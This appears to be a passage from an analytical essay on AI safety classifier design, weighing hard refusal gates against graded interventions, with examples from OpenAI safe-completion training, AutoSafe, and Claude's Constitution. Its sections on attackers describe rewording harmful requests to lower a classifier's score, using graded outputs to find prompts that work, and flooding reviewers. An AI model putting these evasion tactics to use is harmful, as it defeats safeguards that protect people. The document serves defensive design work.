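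A hard rule can be unpredictable for users because a small change in wording can reverse the outcome. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3, which was trained either to answer or to refuse. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. The model fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. A graded response would at least have made the two answers more similar.

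### People who try to lower the score

Suppose an attacker rewrites a harmful request to lower its score from 0.9. If the score falls to 0.6, a gate at 0.5 still blocks the request completely, while a graded tool is a third weaker. If it falls to 0.4, the gate does nothing, but the graded tool still applies 40% of its strength. At 0.01, both are practically useless. Neither form is better against every attacker, although a hard gate with a low threshold, such as 0.02, stays effective at lower scores than either.

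A graded response can also help an attacker search for a prompt that works. If each small reduction in the score produces a slightly more useful answer, the attacker can tell which rewrites are working and build on them. With a hard block, the attacker learns only that the last attempt failed. Services can reduce this problem by using a few levels of response instead of a continuous scale.

A tool's response to uncertainty matters more than how finely it grades its interventions. If it intervenes less strongly when it is unsure, as a support gate does, an attacker can weaken the intervention by sending unusual messages. If it instead responds to uncertainty with human review or a more cautious answer, the attacker has to make it confidently classify a message as safe, which is harder. But an attacker can still flood the reviewers with unusual, harmless messages.

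It is unclear how hard it is to get a confident verdict from Jev. Lee and colleagues added reassuring sentences, such as claims of authority, to 801 harmful responses. At most 1.7% of the verdicts changed, and none of the confident ones did. But they also cite work in which natural additions to the context changed confident decisions by models of this type. Jev's resistance to a few stock phrases is therefore weak evidence that it would resist a determined attacker.

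### Where hard rules are better

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, generally favours judgement over rules. It makes exceptions where errors would be very harmful, where judgement may not be robust, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. These reasons concern a model's own judgement, but they also apply to a classifier's score.

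When the possible harm is extreme, the probabilities that matter are too small to check. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false block, the expected-cost rule blocks any message whose probability of harm is above about one in a million. To confirm with 95% confidence that messages with a certain score are harmful no more often than that, reviewers would need to label about three million of them and find no harm. No operator will do this for every kind of message, so a claim that such a message is safe enough to answer relies on an untested estimate.

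A hard rule for a whole category of requests avoids much of this problem. A service might refuse all requests for help making a pathogen more transmissible, however innocent the person seems. It still needs a classifier to recognise these requests, and the classifier will miss some. But recognising the subject of a request is usually easier than estimating the chance that the person means harm.

A hard rule will sometimes be wrong, as when a legitimate vaccine researcher gets the same refusal as everyone else. Askell and colleagues accept such errors in edge cases, but they limit their absolute rules to flagrant cases and leave unclear ones to judgement. This limit is important because a hard rule with a vague boundary involves the same uncertainty as a graded tool, but the uncertainty is harder to see because it lies in the decision about whether the rule applies.

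Hard rules are also the better default when nobody can check the confidence estimates, as in a new language with no labelled examples. A graded tool would still produce precise-looking strengths, but they would mean very little. Until labels exist, a cruder rule is easier to defend, such as sending every doubtful message in that language to a reviewer or giving them all the same cautious answer.

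### Designs that combine the two

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, combine a graded response with a hard trigger in systems that control machines. Their method, AutoSafe, mixes the action proposed by a learning controller with the action of a simpler fallback controller that engineers have shown to be safe:

$$\text{action} = (1-\lambda)\times\text{learned action} + \lambda\times\text{safe action}.$$

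The weight $\lambda$ depends on the safety margin $m$, which is 1 when the system is well within its limits and 0 at the boundary:

$$\lambda = \frac{e^{k(1-m)} - 1}{e^{k} - 1}.$$

The system learns the sharpness $k$, which determines how late the fallback takes over. Halfway to the boundary, at a margin of $m = 0.5$, the fallback's weight $\lambda$ is 0.38 with $k = 1$ and 0.08 with $k = 5$. At $m = 0.1$, the weights are 0.85 and 0.60. At the boundary, $\lambda$ is 1 for any $k$, so the fallback has complete control. If the monitor detects an imminent violation, it sets the margin to 0, which triggers the same full takeover.

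The graded part is meant to help the controller learn. When a hard filter replaces a dangerous action, the outcome no longer depends on what the controller proposed, so the controller learns little about how to avoid the danger, much as in a GRPO group where all the rewards are equal. When the proposed action is mixed with the fallback, a better proposal still leads to a better outcome until the fallback takes over completely.

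Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with several other methods, including a hard switch to a safe controller (SimplexRL) and an adaptive mixture with no hard trigger (AdaLam). Higher returns are better:

| Task | Hard switch: return, violations | Mixture without trigger: return, violations | AutoSafe: return, violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 384.5, 0 | 473.7, 39.8 | 477.7, 0 |
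| Controlling blood glucose | −124.0, 0 | −384.1, 0 | −131.2, 0 |
| Flying a quadrotor | 17.5, 50.0 | 88.8, 47,149.6 | 740.8, 0 |
| Walking with a four-legged robot | 1,880.5, 0.2 | 477.4, 960.6 | 2,015.2, 0 |

AutoSafe had no violations in any task, and its advantage on the quadrotor was very large. The case for grading is weaker on the other tasks. The hard switch did slightly better on blood glucose, and the difference on the walking robot was much smaller than the variation between runs. The mixture without a trigger was often unsafe, but its weights were chosen for performance alone, so it differs from AutoSafe in more than the missing trigger.

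The design is harder to apply to a language model. AutoSafe needs a fallback that is known to be safe and a margin calculated from a model of the physical system. A refusal can serve as a fallback, but no detector measures a comparable distance to harm, and nobody can average a refusal with an answer word by word. The nearest equivalent would be to steer activations more strongly as the detector's probability rises and to stop the response above a set score. The stop would not trigger when the detector confidently missed harm, so this approach could not offer AutoSafe's guarantee.

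OpenAI has used a related combination in training. To replace the choice between answering and refusing, Yuan and colleagues gave each response the reward

$$\text{helpfulness} \times \text{safety},$$

with both scores between 0 and 1. A minor breach of policy lowers the safety score, while a severe one sets it to 0 and removes the reward altogether. Suppose that a bare refusal scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, a general answer without dangerous details scores 0.7 and 1, and a full set of instructions scores 1 and 0. Their rewards are 0.2, 0.7 and 0, so training favours the general answer. The safety score here grades how serious a breach is, not how sure the grader is, so an uncertain grader would still need one of the corrections for uncertain rewards.

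In a controlled comparison, people rated 90% of the graded model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the graded model's response more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The failures that remained with the graded method were also milder. In a comparison of released models, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers about biological risks were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though these models differed in many other ways. OpenAI kept a hard rule for clear cases, so the model should still refuse if the user states an intention to cause harm.

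Tao and colleagues combine the two forms in the opposite order, applying a hard check first and then a graded score within its limits. A rule-based checker marks each mathematical answer right or wrong, and a reward model then ranks the answers within each group. With a band of 0.05, wrong answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and right ones between 0.95 and 1.05. A wrong answer can never outrank a right one, but eight wrong answers can still get different rewards, which gives the model something to learn from. Qwen3-4B, trained this way on problems with easily checked answers, scored 66.3% on harder-to-check problems, compared with 57.1% using the checker alone and 54.6% using the reward model alone. Simply blending the two scores made training unstable.

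This works because the checker can be trusted when it accepts an answer. In a test on 750 responses, the version used in training accepted no wrong ones. Safety has no equivalent checker, and a gate based on Jev would put Jev's confident misses in the same band as good refusals. Ranking responses within the band might still push some of those misses down, as in the example with seven refusals, but combining the gate with ranking has not yet been tested in safety training.

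### Choosing a combination

The right design depends mainly on how bad the worst error is and on what the operator can check:

| Conditions | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| Errors are moderate and reversible, and the operator has checked calibration on current traffic | Graded strength with a maximum |
| Harm would be extreme, and the type of request is easy to recognise | Hard block for that type, graded responses for related subjects |
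| Nobody has checked the confidence on this kind of input | One fixed cautious response, or review, until labels are available |
| A proven fallback and a measurable safety margin exist | Graded control up to the boundary, with a hard trigger there |
| Training has a checker that almost never accepts a bad answer | Hard check first, with a graded score ranking answers on each side |
| Training has only a fallible judge | Graded reward plus a helpfulness reward, with two outside guards and human labels on confident passes |
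| Attackers can make repeated attempts | Hard limit at a low score, a few coarse levels of response below it, and review of uncertain cases |

Several of these conditions can hold at once. A Swahili request about pathogens may be both extremely dangerous and outside the data used to test the detector. The hard rule should then come first, because an untested score is a poor reason to make an exception. No such rule applies to the Swahili question about paracetamol, and refusing to answer it could harm a child. A better fixed response, whatever the score, is to give emergency advice and a poison centre's number immediately, and have someone who reads Swahili review the case.
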